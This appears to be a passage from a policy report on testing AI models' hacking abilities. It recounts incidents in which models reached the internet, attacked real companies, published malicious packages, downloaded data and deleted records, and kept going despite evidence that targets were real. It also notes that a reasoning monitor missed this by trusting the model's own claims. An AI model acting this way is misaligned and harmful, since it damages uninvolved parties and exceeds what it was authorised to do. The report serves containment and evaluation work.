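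Mistakes in the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same thing when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. When Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation, they found similar behaviour in models from several developers, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

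### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic's models were online because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

| Model | What it did |
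|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated third parties' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
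| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

These incidents did more damage than AISI's, since the models actually got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

The first three incidents came to light after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. That search missed some records, including those of the fourth incident, which happened in January. A broader search of 481 million records, most not from cyber tests, found nothing else as serious. It is worrying that a company could take six months to learn that its model had broken into somebody's systems, and the delay is a good argument for watching tests while they run.

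Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat differently, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

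Newer models seem safer than Mythos 5, but still not safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, and the same doubt applies to any safe test of this behaviour.

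Progress also differs between developers. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so testers can't assume that a developer's next model will make fewer of them.

### Containing a test

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October AISI reported that it had made all three, with help from the NCSC.

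It now controls internet access much more tightly, and staff must justify any access they grant. It also monitors tests as they run, to flag or block actions outside the task. It has reassessed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. The August report had also promised more checks that tasks are correctly specified and that models can solve them in the intended way.

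AISI called the changes the first phase of its work, and it could resume most but not all of its testing. In August it had also said it was checking older tests for similar behaviour and arranging an outside review by METR. The November misconfiguration in Zero Energy suggests that setting up tests correctly is still difficult. The mistake made the result harder to interpret, but it did not endanger outsiders because this time the models had no internet access.

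In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government took the same view in its November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and practice at shutting down a test in an emergency.

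The incidents strongly support this advice. Anthropic's prompts were wrong about internet access, and the models didn't reliably stop when they saw evidence of the error. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. The company's newer monitors, which can block a model while it works, caught this behaviour reliably. AISI's first warning came from network traffic, which doesn't depend on how a model explains its actions.

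An owner's permission to test a live system covers only that system. In July, the agents targeted people who maintained or used public software and had no connection to the tests. Even with permission, a live test therefore needs a technical barrier around whatever the owner has agreed to expose, and someone who can stop the model immediately.

Outside testing also creates risks, because more organisations will hold models with the safeguards switched off. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on these risks and produced a matrix showing which risks each kind of access creates. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner, and Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

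### What to measure

Testers have not settled on a common standard. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from a network of institutes representing nine countries and the European Union. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to shared standards, not impose them.

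Testers first need a clear idea of the attacker. When CAISI expanded its testing programme, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them".

Published studies already include most of the measurements a good test needs, though no single study has all of them. Epoch AI's distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it would have helped with the hackathons, because a department knows much more about its exposure when it learns how many of its findings led to a working exploit, not just how many findings there were.

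Tests should measure the time and cost of reaching a verified exploit, including failed attempts. Irregular's cost per success measures cost this way. Xiao and colleagues reported the time of the fastest attempt, and the time of a typical attempt would also be useful. For real systems, the cost should also include pay for the people who check the results.

Most tests run too few trials to show that an exploit works reliably. Even the three successes in a row that Lee and Brumley require are consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%, using a 95% confidence interval. Showing that an exploit works at least 90% of the time would take about 35 successes in a row. Running that many trials on every task would be wasteful, so AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps repeating tasks where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable.

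Testers should run every task with mitigations on and off, allowing the same number of attempts, which goes further than ExploitGym did. AISI should likewise run a model on the same network with and without a security team, to measure how much the team helps. Reporting how soon the team noticed the model, as well as whether it stopped the attack, would be useful.

Human baselines are the weakest part of the published work. AISI has timed people on only some of its tasks, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor the hackathon teams had a human comparison group. A fair comparison would give security engineers the same code and the same amount of time as the models, along with their usual tools.

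Researchers disagree about whether a program alone should determine if an exploit succeeded, or whether a language model should also check which flaw the exploit used. For a real system, the program's result matters most, because the owner needs to know if someone got in by any route. The language model's check becomes important when the owner has to decide which flaw to fix.

### What to publish, and when

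Evaluators publish scores fairly freely but are more careful about releasing the tests. AISI said in its 2024 *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that many of its results are too sensitive to release. The UK government says it published AISI's trends report to improve transparency and public understanding. AISI also shares its findings with AI companies and national security partners. It is more open with software, and has released optstop and Transect, a tool that helps testers follow what an agent did.

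This division is sensible because a success rate, a cost and a list of which defences were on help people decide how urgently to act, but are of little use to an attacker. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker and adds little to that decision. Some material is harder to classify, such as full records of a model's attempts, which outsiders need in order to check for cheating but which may also contain a usable method. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis.

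The United States may be moving towards keeping its test results secret. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on advanced models. The outlet links this to an executive order from June. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so if the instruction dates from June, it can't have covered every report. If only the assessments of American models stay secret, the public will lose an independent check on the companies with the most capable models.

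Testers should report incidents faster than they publish test results. AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where the agents had been active, so that the two could remove what the agents had left behind. Because Anthropic published quickly in July, it gave an explanation that it later withdrew. Publishing then was still better than waiting until September, because other laboratories might have been running tests with the same weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged them to carry out similar reviews.

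When a test on real software turns up a new flaw, the maintainers need to hear about it before the public does, as Mozilla did from Epoch AI. The British departments likewise fixed their critical weaknesses before the government described the hackathons. Models strain the usual 90-day disclosure convention in two ways. They find flaws faster than people can fix them, as the backlog from Anthropic's open-source scanning shows. And once a patch is out, a model may need only hours to build an exploit from it. Publishing technical details on the day of the patch therefore helps attackers while most users are still exposed, so testers should usually wait until most have installed it.

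Maintainers also need reports that somebody has checked. The hackathon teams found that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can validate them, and curl's maintainers had the same experience with OSS-Scanner. AISI advises organisations to work through the NCSC's ten questions about using AI to find vulnerabilities, to make sure they can handle the findings.
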